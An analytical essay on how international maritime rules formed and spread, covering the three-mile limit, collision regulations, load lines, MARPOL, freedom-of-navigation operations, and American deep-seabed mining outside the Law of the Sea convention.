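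A second conference met in 1960 to settle what the first had left unresolved. Eighteen developing countries proposed letting each state choose a territorial sea of any width up to twelve miles, and lost by 39 votes to 36. Canada and the United States proposed a six-mile territorial sea and a fishing zone extending six miles beyond it, where foreign fleets that had fished there for five years could continue for another ten. In the final vote, 54 states supported this proposal and 28 opposed it, with five abstentions, leaving it one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. The head of the American delegation blamed Chile, Ecuador and Japan for withdrawing their support at the last minute.

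A different result in the 1960 vote would not have saved the three-mile limit, because its two main defenders had already offered to give it up. The open question was whether six miles or twelve would replace it.

Outside the conferences, the United States let the wider claims stand. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Three Mile Limit* (1967) observed that Washington had not vigorously contested claims of up to twelve miles and had "honored those claims in fact, if not in theory". When Ecuador and Peru seized American tuna boats far offshore, Congress arranged in 1954 to reimburse the owners for their fines. Paying fines is a cheaper way to keep fishermen content than sending warships, but it also teaches other coastal states that seizures carry little risk.

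### The Cod Wars

Iceland depended on fish for most of its exports, and it extended its exclusive fishing limit to twelve miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. British trawlers kept fishing inside each new limit, and Britain sent warships to protect them. Icelandic patrol vessels tried to arrest the trawlers or cut their nets, and ships repeatedly rammed each other.

Iceland got most of what it wanted each time. Britain accepted the twelve-mile limit in 1961, agreed to restrict its catch within 50 miles in 1973, and accepted a small temporary quota within 200 miles in 1976. The International Court of Justice recognised in 1974 that Iceland had preferential fishing rights because it was especially dependent on its coastal fisheries, but declined to decide whether a 50-mile exclusive zone was valid in general. From 1977 Britain had its own 200-mile fishing zone.

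These disputes concerned fishing rights, and Iceland did not claim full sovereignty out to 200 miles. Still, keeping foreign coasts open to trawlers was one of Gwyer's three reasons for wanting a narrow limit, and the Royal Navy could not secure that access against a country with a handful of patrol boats. Frigates could stop an arrest but could not make fishing under escort profitable. Sinking an ally's patrol boats over cod was out of the question, and Iceland could threaten to close a NATO base that Britain's allies needed. The outcome is good evidence that governments are often not free to use their naval capacity, though it is poor evidence of what that capacity can achieve without such constraints.

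### How twelve miles won

When the third UN conference on the law of the sea began in 1973, more states followed the three-mile limit than in 1930, but they made up a much smaller share of the total.

| Width of territorial waters | States in 1930 | States in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 19 | 25 |
| 4 to 10 miles | 16 | 15 |
| 12 miles | 0 | 66 |
| 200 miles | 0 | 8 |

The 1930 figures are the British delegation's tally and omit the Soviet Union, while the 1973 figures come from the UN Division for Ocean Affairs and the Law of the Sea. The two sets of states differ greatly, and many of those added by 1973 were former colonies where the colonial rulers had applied the three-mile limit. Some kept that limit after independence, but most chose a wider one.

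By then the naval powers cared less about the exact width of the territorial sea than about passage through straits. A twelve-mile limit would place more than 100 international straits under the sovereignty of coastal states, including Gibraltar, which is 8 miles wide, and Hormuz, which is 21. Ships would keep a right of *innocent passage*, meaning passage that does not threaten the coastal state, but submarines would have to surface and aircraft could not fly over without permission. The United States and the Soviet Union both found these restrictions unacceptable.

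The 1982 Convention settled the matter by giving coastal states twelve miles of territorial sea and rights over resources out to 200 miles. In exchange, ships and aircraft got *transit passage*, a right to go through straits without interruption. This preserved the freedom of movement for which the naval powers had wanted the three-mile limit. Britain kept three miles for its own waters until 1987, and the United States, which never joined the convention, did so until 1988.

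### Which explanation fits which period?

In *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) set out several explanations of why international rules change and apply them to the oceans. In the economic explanation, governments replace an old rule when new technology and growing trade make it costly. According to another, based on overall power, the strongest states write the rules and rewrite them when the balance shifts. A variant of this counts only the power that matters in the field itself, such as ships and navies at sea. In the last explanation, the procedures and votes of international organisations can give weak states influence that their resources would not.

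In Keohane and Nye's account, power explains the British period reasonably well, though we can't tell from this case which of two kinds of power mattered, because Britain led in both. Power explains less after 1945, when the United States was stronger than Britain had ever been and the rule weakened anyway. Economic change explains that weakening better, since offshore drilling had become practical and American companies wanted the oil. The organisational explanation becomes more useful after 1967, when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, called in the UN General Assembly for an international regime for the seabed. The negotiations that followed drew in more than 160 states, most of which had neither large fleets nor the means to drill in deep water.

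The division into periods is a little too neat. Votes already mattered in 1930, when Italy could tell the country that owned half the world's ocean-going ships that its opinion counted as only one vote.

### Enforcement or indifference?

There are two competing explanations for why the rule lasted so long. One is that Britain enforced it. Koh writes that the British upheld it for over a hundred years by precept, example and, where necessary, force. In the early 1950s, a Foreign Office official likewise called naval power the "real force" behind narrow limits and its decline the ultimate cause of their collapse. The other explanation is that most states did not yet want the resources beyond three miles, so they gave up almost nothing by obeying the rule.

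The exceptions suggest that enforcement does not fully explain why the three-mile limit lasted. Scandinavia kept its four-mile limit, and Spain and Portugal their six-mile limits, throughout the period when Britain was most able to object. Enforcement also explains the limit's collapse poorly. As Britain declined, the United States soon had even more naval power, but its interests had become divided between free movement and offshore oil.

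Figures on resources give some support to the second explanation, that few states wanted the resources. Offshore oil production rose from under a million tons in 1954 to nearly 400 million by the late 1960s, and the world's fish catch rose from 16 million tonnes in 1950 to 71 million in 1979. But the catch had already been about 15 million tons in 1938, so Chile and Peru made their 200-mile claims before the great expansion. They may have acted on what they saw off their own coasts, or on what they expected. The debates of 1930 are a bigger problem for the explanation, because the delegates talked more about smuggling and military attack than about fish, and hardly at all about oil. To fit those debates, the explanation has to become that few states wanted anything badly enough, which is harder to check.

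Indifference probably explains more of the rule's long life than British power does, while British power explains why the common limit stayed as low as three miles. The two causes are hard to separate because Britain weakened in the same decades that drilling and industrial fishing spread.

Diplomatic archives could help show whether enforcement or indifference sustained the three-mile limit. If it was enforcement, the archives should contain many cases in which a government prepared a wider claim and dropped it after a British warning. If it was indifference, such drafts should be rare before a state had trawlers, smugglers or warships to worry about. Comparing coasts would also help. If enforcement sustained the limit, states within easy reach of the Royal Navy should have kept to three miles even where the fishing was rich, and states with little to gain at sea should still have widened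 their waters once British power receded. If indifference did, claims should have followed the fish and the oil, regardless of whose navy was nearby.

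## Did shipping rules written by one or two states spread without a treaty?

The collision rules that Britain and France introduced in 1863 spread to nearly all the main trading nations in under two years, without a treaty. No standard for the width of territorial waters had spread in a similar way. Rules that cost shipowners money, such as limits on how much cargo a ship may carry, spread more slowly. Their spread depended on states with busy ports applying them to foreign ships, and most were eventually written into treaties.

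### From river customs to a common code

Early steamship captains followed local rules. *The Colregs and the Princess Alice* (Kemp, 2007) describes how ships kept to the port side of the Mersey and the starboard side of the Thames. In 1840 Trinity House, which runs England's lighthouses, set out national rules, and Parliament gave them legal force in 1846. When two ships met in open water, both had to turn to starboard. Kemp considers this rule seriously flawed because it worked only if both officers saw a risk. If one officer expected the ships to pass clear and the other turned, the turn could cause a collision.

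In 1863 Britain replaced the rule with a code of twenty articles on lights, fog signals and steering, which it had worked out with France. From 1 June the code applied to British and French ships everywhere and to ships of any flag in British waters. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, other maritime governments received copies with a note on the importance of consistent rules for ships of every flag.

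Parliament had also let foreign governments join by telling London that they were willing for the code to cover their ships outside British waters. The Crown then issued an order extending the code to those ships, and British courts treated them as British when applying it. The London Gazette's *Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* printed one such order, for Turkey, the Papal States and Chile, in November 1863.

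Britain made an open offer, and other governments accepted it one by one without promising each other anything, so the procedure was more than copying but less than a treaty. The United States did not reply to the offer, but Congress passed its own act on 29 April 1864. Albro's *The Steering and Sailing Rules for Preventing Collisions at Sea* describes this act as substantially the British one, and Britain took it as consent.

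The U.S. Supreme Court later listed 33 states that had adopted the rules by the end of 1864, counting Britain and France. Seven of them were German states, including Lübeck and Oldenburg, so there were fewer than 33 independent decisions. Even so, the list includes almost every state with ships on the Atlantic.

States took much longer to settle how to divide the loss when both ships were at fault. Their rules differed, and each favoured some owners over others. Lawyers discussed a common rule at a congress in Antwerp in 1885, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume II*, but states did not agree on a convention until 1910.

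### What an officer gained by showing the right lights

The 1863 code let an officer work out another ship's type and heading at night. Screens kept the green starboard light and the red port light from showing across the bow, so a green light alone meant he was seeing the ship's starboard side, and red and green together meant it was coming straight at him. If there was no white light above the colours, the ship was under sail, and a steamer had to keep out of its way.

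The steering rules let an officer predict what the other ship would do next. Whenever the code required one ship to keep clear, it required the other to hold its course, as The New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Collision Regulations* set out for that colony's seafarers in May 1863. Thomas Gray, a British official, put the rules into verse in 1867, including the couplet "Green to green or red to red, / Perfect safety, go ahead". An officer who invented his own signals would have confused everyone he met and gained nothing, so the rules were largely self-enforcing, as coordination rules are.

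Crews did not necessarily obey the rules their governments adopted. J. C. Carter, who represented the owners of the sunken ship in *The Scotia*, told the Supreme Court that sailing ships away from the shore commonly showed no coloured lights, even after 1864. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the judges did not address the claim, but it is plausible because lamps burned oil all night and a ship in mid-ocean might go days without meeting another.

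A common interest in having one rule does not always produce one. After a conference in 1926, Niblack, in *Summary of Data on Safety of Life at Sea and Lifesaving*, counted about 26 systems of buoys around the world and about as many systems of storm warnings. A conference in Washington had proposed uniform buoys in 1889. Another in St Petersburg modified the proposal in 1912, and the three countries that adopted the new version added to the confusion. A likely reason buoys differed from ships' lights is that a ship takes its lights into everyone's waters, while a buoy stays on one coast, where local pilots already know what it means. A government must also pay to replace its own buoys, though many of the benefits go to foreign ships.

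### The *Scotia* and the *Berkshire*

Around midnight on 8 April 1867, the British steamer *Scotia* met the American sailing ship *Berkshire* near the middle of the Atlantic. The *Scotia* was bound from Liverpool to New York, and the *Berkshire* from New Orleans to Le Havre. The *Berkshire* showed no coloured lights, only a single white light fixed at the bow about four feet above the deck.

The officer on the *Scotia* saw a white light close to the water and took it for the masthead light of a distant steamer. He did not worry about the missing coloured lights, because the code required the white light to be visible at five miles and the coloured ones only at two. The ships would have passed safely if both had kept their courses. But the *Berkshire*'s crew, after first steering away, turned across the *Scotia*'s bow. The *Scotia* turned away, slowed and reversed her engines, but the ships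 collided and the *Berkshire* sank with her cargo.

Her owners sued in New York and lost in two courts before they appealed to the Supreme Court. Carter admitted that the ship had carried the wrong light under American law. He argued that the American statute was a domestic regulation with no force on the high seas between ships of different nations, so a British steamer could not rely on it. English judges had repeatedly ruled the same way about British statutes. One of those rulings had gone against Sears, the principal owner in the *Berkshire* case, when he tried to rely on a British statute in a British court.

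The judges decided against him for several reasons. They cleared the steamer under the older sea law. They also noted that most ships on that route were British or American and that both countries had the same rules on lights, so the officer could reasonably assume that a white light meant a steamer.

Neither reason settled which law bound the *Berkshire*. The judges pointed out that if British and American rules had conflicted, each ship would have had to obey its own government, and no court could fairly condemn it for doing so. They therefore looked for a law above both statutes. They found it in general acceptance, which had already turned the old sea codes into law. They reasoned that maritime law could not keep up with new kinds of ships unless states could change it by consent. The judges concluded that the rules had become obligatory "by common consent of mankind." Because the rules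 were now part of the law of nations, the steamer's owners did not have to prove each foreign statute in court.

The judges applied this conclusion only "so far as relates to these vessels", meaning the ships of states that had accepted the rules. They did not decide whether the rules bound a ship whose government had never adopted them. The case is therefore good evidence that parallel national laws can become common law among the states that pass them, but weak evidence that such laws can bind anyone else.

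### What the conventions added

States that copied the 1863 code also copied its mistakes. Its drafters left out a sound rule, that steamers should keep to the starboard side of narrow channels, in their hurry to abandon the old turning rule. A British committee recommended restoring it in 1876, but the government did not do so until 1880. In September 1878 the collier *Bywell Castle* struck the *Princess Alice*, a pleasure steamer, on the Thames, and about 600 people drowned. Kemp thinks the *Princess Alice*'s captain might have turned the other way if the rule had been in force, though nobody can know because he died in the disaster.

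Rules that many governments had copied were slow to revise. Delegates from 21 countries revised the code in Washington in 1889, and Congress enacted the new version in 1890, but it did not take effect in the United States until July 1897. *Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea and as to Signals of Distress* (1910) records that in 1910 Britain was still applying its rules to foreign ships on the basis of their governments' assent. A complete revision drafted in London in 1929 failed because governments never ratified it. Ships kept using the older rules, which suggests that those rules did not depend on the treaty process.

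Conferences in 1948 and 1960 produced new versions of the rules. The UK Parliament's *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* describes the 1960 version as a multilateral treaty in force from September 1965. The rules now have their own convention, adopted in 1972 and in force since July 1977.

These agreements barely changed how ships pass each other. Harley told seafarers in *The Collision Regulations 1972* that the general rule of the road was unchanged, although the articles were in a new order. The conventions did make the rules easier to revise, since an amendment can now take effect on a set date unless enough governments object.

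Treaties also helped with a problem that parallel national laws could not easily solve. Kemp writes that the rule for ships meeting head-on contributed to many collisions over the next hundred years and that nobody could devise a better one. Instead, one-way lanes were created in busy waters such as the Dover Strait so that fewer ships would meet head-on. Somebody has to decide where the lanes go, and IMO's *COLREG* explains that the 1972 convention applies to those adopted by the International Maritime Organization.

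A powerful state can also find an established convention hard to change. On American inland waters, one ship uses its whistle to propose which side to pass on, and the other repeats the signal if it agrees. An American delegate proposed this system for worldwide use in 1948. Kemp thinks it would save lives and finds it hard to understand why other states never accepted it. By 1948, officers elsewhere had used whistles for half a century to announce a turn they were already making, and American naval power gave them no reason to relearn the signal.

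### Load lines in British ports

An owner who overloads a ship earns more from each voyage and leaves most of the danger to the crew. He gains by breaking a limit on loading even if everyone else follows it, which is not true of the rules on lights. In 1876, after a campaign by the politician Samuel Plimsoll, Britain required its merchant ships to carry a *load line*, a mark on the hull that must stay above the water. The rule was nearly useless until 1890 because owners could choose where to paint the line. Parliament then made them follow official tables.

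British shipowners then complained that foreign competitors could load deeper in the same ports. An act of 1906 extended the rules to foreign ships in British ports and allowed exemptions for ships from countries with equally effective rules. A foreign government could therefore spare its shipowners a British inspection by adopting similar rules. Britain could make this offer because many foreign ships came to load its coal and officials could check the mark from the quayside.

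But the load-line rule took far longer to become general than the rules on lights had. Loading limits were already on the agenda in Washington in 1889, and the British government was still preparing an international conference on them in 1914. States agreed on a load-line convention in 1930, 54 years after the first British act. The rule's effect on deaths at sea is hard to isolate because steam was replacing sail during the same decades.

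### What an inspector can see

Oil pollution offers an unusually good comparison of two kinds of rule. Tankers used to fill some empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others with it, then pump the oily mixture overboard. This put about 400 tons of oil into the sea on an average voyage (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*). States restricted the practice through the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), negotiated in 1973 and modified in 1978.

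One set of MARPOL rules limited the oil a tanker could discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, the discharge could leave no visible trace of oil. Further out, the limit was 60 litres per mile, and a tanker could discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on any ballast voyage. Aircraft and patrol ships had to catch violations of the first two limits at sea. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could check the third, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But the exporting countries had little reason to police pollution on other countries' beaches.

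The other set of rules required equipment. Depending on its age, a large tanker needed separate ballast tanks, a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both. An inspector in any port could see whether the equipment was there, and a port state could detain a ship that lacked it.

| | Discharge limits | Separate ballast tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or saving for the ship | Careful procedures could save $17,000 per voyage in oil | $5 million to install, plus $1,500 per voyage |
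| Industry's view | Generally in favour | Opposed by most shipping states |
| Where inspectors could find a breach | At sea, or in oil-exporting ports | In any port, or during construction |

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that tanker owners complied much more with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, although cost alone would suggest the opposite. The saving in the table overstates the incentive to obey the discharge limits, because independent tanker owners carried other people's oil and had little reason to conserve it. Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to several features of the equipment rules. Breaches were easy to see, penalties were credible, and governments could rely on existing inspections. The rules also prevented violations at the shipyard instead of trying to deter captains at sea.

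The comparison is persuasive because both rules covered the same countries in the same years. But both rules were part of a treaty, so the comparison can't show whether an equipment rule would have worked without one. Installed equipment is also only a proxy for clean water, because a crew can misuse a washing system, and an inspector who checks only that it is on board may never find out.

### Pooling inspections

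European ports inspect foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, which is not a treaty. Fourteen maritime authorities each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports and to share the results. Ports can detain dangerous ships until the owners repair them. Authorities in Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region signed similar memoranda in 1992 and 1993.

An informal promise was probably enough because each authority already had legal power over ships in its own ports and each benefited when its neighbours inspected too. Otherwise, an owner could avoid a strict port by sending a bad ship to the next one along the coast. However, the standards inspectors apply come mostly from treaties. Several of these, including MARPOL, require a party to treat ships from outside the treaty no more favourably than its own, so a shipowner can't escape the rules by registering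 in a country that never joined. The memorandum is strong evidence that states can enforce rules informally, but much weaker evidence that they can write them informally.

The inspection target measures effort. Its effect on safety is harder to judge, because the number of detained ships rises when ships are in worse condition or when inspectors get stricter.

### When enough ports require the same thing

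In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett offers an explanation of how rules like the one on ballast tanks can spread. He argues that a treaty succeeds only if it changes incentives so that the parties benefit from cooperating. Tanker equipment suits this approach because a tanker is worth more to its owner if it can enter more ports. As more ports require the equipment, more owners install it, and as more tankers carry it, the next port loses less trade by requiring it too. At some point the process *tips*, meaning that the remaining ports and owners join out of self-interest.

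Mitchell's figures allow a rough estimate of when an owner would install separate ballast tanks. Ignoring interest, the tanks cost $250,000 a year when spread over twenty years, and ten voyages a year add $15,000. If access to all ports earns the owner a profit of $1 million a year, installing the tanks pays once the ports that require them provide a little more than a quarter of that profit.

The table gives invented figures for ten equally busy ports. Each port gains cleaner beaches from the rule but loses trade from tankers that don't comply.

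| Ports that require the equipment | Tankers that carry it | Ports that would gain by requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 15% | 1 |
| 3 | 40% | 6 |
| 6 | 80% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

If two ports adopt the rule, one gives up and only the other keeps it. If three adopt it, three more soon gain by joining, and then so do the other four. The rule therefore spreads only if at least three ports begin, and a treaty can help by assuring the first few that they won't be alone. MARPOL, for example, could take effect only when at least fifteen states, together holding half of the world's merchant tonnage, had joined. A single country with enough trade could also start the spread by itself, much as a large financial centre can set terms for foreign banks.

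Tipping is less likely if owners can send new tankers to strict ports and old ones everywhere else. The strict ports then get clean ships without improving the ships used elsewhere, and the lax ports become more attractive to owners of substandard ones.

### The American double-hull rule

The United States had tried to start this process in the 1970s. The U.S. Coast Guard studied extending American requirements for separate ballast tanks to foreign tankers carrying oil to or from American ports. Washington also proposed *double hulls*, which put a second wall between the oil and the sea. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) reports that other states accepted the ballast-tank rules largely to avoid that more expensive demand. Britain had led earlier efforts against oil pollution, and Mitchell attributes much of the later strengthening of the regime to the change from British to American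 leadership, because the United States cared more about the problem and had far more power to influence others.

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. The act required new tankers trading in American waters to have double hulls, a requirement other states had avoided, and set dates for excluding older single-hulled ships. It applied to tankers of every flag, so owners could avoid it only by giving up the American market, which was the largest for imported oil.

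In 1992 the parties to MARPOL amended the convention to require double hulls or an approved alternative on new tankers. The United States accepted only double hulls, so owners who wanted to keep access to the American market had reason to build them even though the treaty allowed alternatives. After tankers broke up off France in 1999 and off Spain in 2002, European governments pressed for an earlier phase-out of single-hull tankers, and the parties moved the phase-out dates forward.

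The sequence fits Barrett's account, with one large market in place of several ports. But other governments had their own oil spills to worry about, and some might have acted without American pressure. Owners also knew from 1992 that a treaty would soon cover the rest of the world, so it is impossible to say how many would have built double hulls for the American trade alone.

The rule's effect on pollution is harder to establish than its spread. The National Research Council's assessment of the act, *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), found that the Coast Guard's spill database identified the vessel in only about a tenth of major casualties, so its committee could not tell whether older tankers polluted more than newer ones. That comparison would have helped the committee estimate the benefit of retiring older tankers early. The act also made owners liable for much larger sums after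 a spill, which gave them a reason to be more careful whatever kind of hull their tankers had.

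## What happens when the strongest state stays outside the treaty?

The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 and has never joined it, yet its navy relies on the convention's rules about passage. American governments say these rules bind all states as customary law. They reject the convention's rules on seabed mining, and since April 2025 they have been preparing to license mines on the deep ocean floor without the consent of the body the convention put in charge of it. Other states mostly tolerated this selective approach for four decades. In 2026 an American mining application moved forward, while Iran, which has not ratified the convention either, closed the Strait of Hormuz to most ships.

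### How practice binds a state that never agreed

Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission* explains that the sense of legal duty that separates custom from habit can also be a sense of legal right. A warship that crosses foreign waters without asking permission can therefore contribute to custom if its government claims a right to do so.

Custom can bind states that never agreed to it. The main exception is the *persistent objector*. Under the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, a state is exempt from a rule if it objected while the rule was still forming, made its objection clear to other states and has maintained it since. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound by it.

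In its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered how a treaty rule can bind a state outside the treaty. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by *equidistance*, with every point on the boundary equally far from both coasts. West Germany had not ratified the 1958 convention that used this method, and because its coast curves inwards, equidistance would have left it with a small share. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become customary law anyway, but the judges disagreed. They held that a treaty rule can become customary law within a short time, but only if state practice in that time is "extensive and virtually uniform" and includes the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected".

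The judges did not say which states those were. In 2006 two US government lawyers used the phrase to criticize a Red Cross study of the customary law of war, arguing that states with a long record of fighting wars should count for more. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, replies that neither the court nor legal scholars had worked out the doctrine, and that a coherent version would give states in the Global South significant power over custom. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, also thinks poorer states can use the doctrine against dominant ones. The Commission's 2018 commentary gives both arguments some support, since it distinguishes being specially affected from being powerful.

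The doctrine of specially affected states may help a naval power less than it expects in disputes over straits. Rules about passage affect the states that own the ships, but they also affect Oman, Indonesia and other states whose waters the ships cross. If both groups count as specially affected and they disagree, practice falls short of the virtual uniformity that customary law requires. Even so, a state with hundreds of warships produces far more practice than a state with ten and has more lawyers to record it, so it has an advantage even if it loses the argument over which states count.

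### Accepting the navigation rules as custom

The final draft of the Law of the Sea convention received 130 votes in favour and four against, with 17 abstentions, according to MacRae, in *Customary International Law and the United Nations' Law of the Sea Treaty*. The four opponents were the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. President Reagan objected mainly to the part on seabed mining. On 10 March 1983 he announced that the United States would not sign the convention but would follow its rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation and overflight. The United States would respect other states' rights in the waters off their coasts if they respected American rights there, and it would not accept attempts to restrict passage. On the same day, he claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States.

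But transit passage was part of a bargain that also gave coastal states wider waters and developing countries a share in the seabed. MacRae reports that the treaty's supporters argued that its provisions created new law, while the United States maintained that they codified custom. If the supporters were right, a state that refused the bargain had no claim to its benefits. Iran took that view in December 1982, when it signed the convention and declared that only parties to it could use transit passage through Hormuz.

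Most lawyers now regard the navigation rules as customary law, so the American view has largely prevailed. The United States did come to accept the wide coastal zones it had long resisted, but this was a modest concession, since a country with coasts on two oceans gains a great deal from its own 200-mile zone.

### What a freedom-of-navigation operation does

The United States set up its Freedom of Navigation programme in 1979, before the convention existed. When a coastal state claims more control over the sea than the United States thinks the law allows, American diplomats protest and the armed forces may act as if the claim did not exist. The Department of War's *Annual Freedom of Navigation Report* describes the aim as preventing the erosion of rights "through acquiescence over time". A single voyage does not create law, but afterwards the coastal state cannot easily say that everyone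 had accepted its claim.

When an American warship challenges a maritime claim, its conduct has to fit the claim being challenged. If a state requires warships to ask permission before entering its territorial sea, an American destroyer sails through without asking. It keeps moving and does nothing threatening, because the United States is claiming only the right of innocent passage. If the United States thinks that a reef has no territorial sea, innocent passage would wrongly suggest that it has one. In May 2017 the destroyer *Dewey* therefore held a man-overboard drill within twelve miles of Mischief Reef, which China occupies. The *Lassen* held no such drill when it sailed past Subi Reef in 2015, and lawyers could not agree on what that voyage had challenged.

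In the year to September 2025, US forces challenged 32 claims by 17 claimants. The annual total has no clear trend. The magazine Seapower reported 37 claims for fiscal year 2021, and Seapower (2023) reported 22 for 2022. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2023 Freedom of Navigation Report* gave 29, and the total fell to 19 in 2024. These figures count claims, not voyages, which the department does not publish. They also measure effort rather than success, because a claim can appear on the list year after year when the challenges have not worked.

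Some evidence in the 2025 list weakens the American position. Ten of the 17 claimants, among them Albania, Bangladesh, Colombia, Oman and Vietnam, want foreign warships to ask permission or give notice before entering the territorial sea. Open rejection of a rule by so many coastal states makes it less certain that the rule is custom, at least for warships. Merchant ships face far less opposition.

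### The limits in the South China Sea

China has required foreign warships to get permission since 1992. According to *Taking Maritime Hegemony and "Double Standards" to the Extreme* (Bao, 2026), the annual reports have listed a challenge to this requirement for eleven years in a row, but China has kept it. When the destroyer *Higgins* sailed near Scarborough Shoal in August 2025, Chinese forces said they had expelled it for entering without permission (*Chinese report challenges legality of US 'freedom of navigation' operations*, 2025). The American navy continues to sail without China giving up its claim to control, which is roughly what the programme can be expected to achieve.

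US naval patrols in the South China Sea could not stop China from building military bases on reefs, which it did on a large scale from 2013. They also did not make China accept a 2016 arbitration ruling that rejected its claim to historic rights over most of the sea. The patrols do little for Filipino fishermen whom the Chinese coastguard keeps away from a reef, because the destroyers pass by and leave.

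Chinese critics also dispute the programme's legitimacy. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, objects that the United States alone decides which claims are excessive. Bao, who works at a Chinese research centre, accuses the United States of sparing its friends. The US navy's manual lists excessive claims by Australia, but the United States last challenged a claimant in Oceania in 2020, when it challenged Samoa, and last challenged the Philippines in 2018. The charge is only partly fair, since the 2025 list of challenged claimants includes the American partners India, Taiwan and Thailand. Bao also found no public report of an operation against China in the first seven months of 2026, though he notes that outsiders cannot easily identify most kinds of operation.

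### A code for ships that meet by chance

In April 2014, 21 navies with forces in the Pacific, including those of China and the United States, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao. It is not legally binding. It includes a set of short radio signals and guidance that ships should keep a safe distance and not point guns, missiles or targeting radar at each other.

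The code's record is mixed. Crews have used the signals routinely, and both navies gain when an officer understands what the other ship is about to do. In 2016 China and the Southeast Asian states agreed to apply the code in the South China Sea. But in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near Gaven Reef, and in June 2023 another cut across the bow of the *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait at about 150 yards. The officers involved presumably knew the code well. China objects to the presence of American warships in those waters, and the Chinese captains came close because they wanted the Americans to leave. A code of signals lets two crews coordinate when both want to avoid a collision, but it helps much less when one of them is using the risk of collision as a threat.

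The code also leaves out coastguards and fishing fleets, which do much of the ramming and blocking in the South China Sea. In August 2025, two days before China announced that it had expelled the *Higgins*, a Chinese navy destroyer collided with a Chinese coastguard cutter near Scarborough Shoal while both were chasing a Philippine coastguard ship.

### Mining the deep seabed

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, while the convention was still under negotiation (Cassidy Levy Kent, *Executive Order Prompts Action on Seabed Mining and Foreign Collaboration*, 2025). The act let American companies apply to mine the ocean floor beyond any state's jurisdiction, and Congress intended it as a stopgap until a treaty was ready. The main target was *polymetallic nodules*, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

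Britain, France, Japan and West Germany passed similar laws. In 1982 and 1984 the industrial states agreed not to license overlapping sites, which gave them a working alternative to the convention. These were written agreements within a small group, so they were closer to a rival treaty than to an informal standard. No company mined under these agreements, because metal prices were too low to make mining profitable.

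The industrial states then used their absence from the convention to renegotiate it. A 1994 agreement removed the duty to transfer mining technology and the limits on production, and reserved a seat for the United States on the council of the new International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on behalf of all states. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined and gave up the alternative system. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate never voted on it, so the United States stayed outside even though it had won most of what it had asked for.

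For thirty years this made little practical difference. According to Solicitors Journal's *The United States reactivation of deep seabed mining under DSHMRA*, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency responsible, had issued no new exploration licence since 1984 and never a permit for commercial mining. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up applications. In January 2026 NOAA published a rule that lets a company apply for exploration and mining at the same time, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that part of the area in the application overlaps with sites that two of the firm's other subsidiaries hold from the Authority.

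The application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, containing an estimated 619 million tonnes of nodules, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). In August NOAA still had to certify it, review the environmental effects and make a final decision. On 9 November the company said that it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Van Dyke, who supports the industry, reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that a senior NOAA official gave a slower timetable at a conference in Japan, promising the first certification of a mining application within two months and the first permit within twelve.

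The government also held its first auction of seabed leases on 19 November, for areas off American Samoa. These leases are in American waters, so they do not challenge the Authority. Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reports that nobody has yet mined the deep sea commercially.

### Has one dissenter undone the seabed rule?

Other governments have objected, but they have not agreed on what to do. The Authority's 172 members ended their assembly in July 2026 without adopting rules for mining, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), although more than 45 states now support a moratorium. The agenda had included asking a court for an opinion on mining by outsiders, which Global Times welcomed in *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* as a way to restrain Washington. The assembly seems not to have made the request,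 since the environmental group WWF said the assembly's only significant decision besides the budget was to give mining companies provisional observer status.

The Authority has more power over companies than over the United States. It is investigating whether The Metals Company's two subsidiaries used their contracts to help the American application. *The Ore Without a Common Court* (Perera, 2026), an independent newsletter, reports that the subsidiaries took the matter to the convention's Seabed Disputes Chamber, which ordered temporary measures in July without deciding who was right. Braw (2026), in *Mining without rules*, doubts that foreign insurers and companies will take part in mining under an American licence. Their participation matters because The Metals Company relies on a ship from a contractor based in Switzerland, a party to the convention, to collect the nodules.

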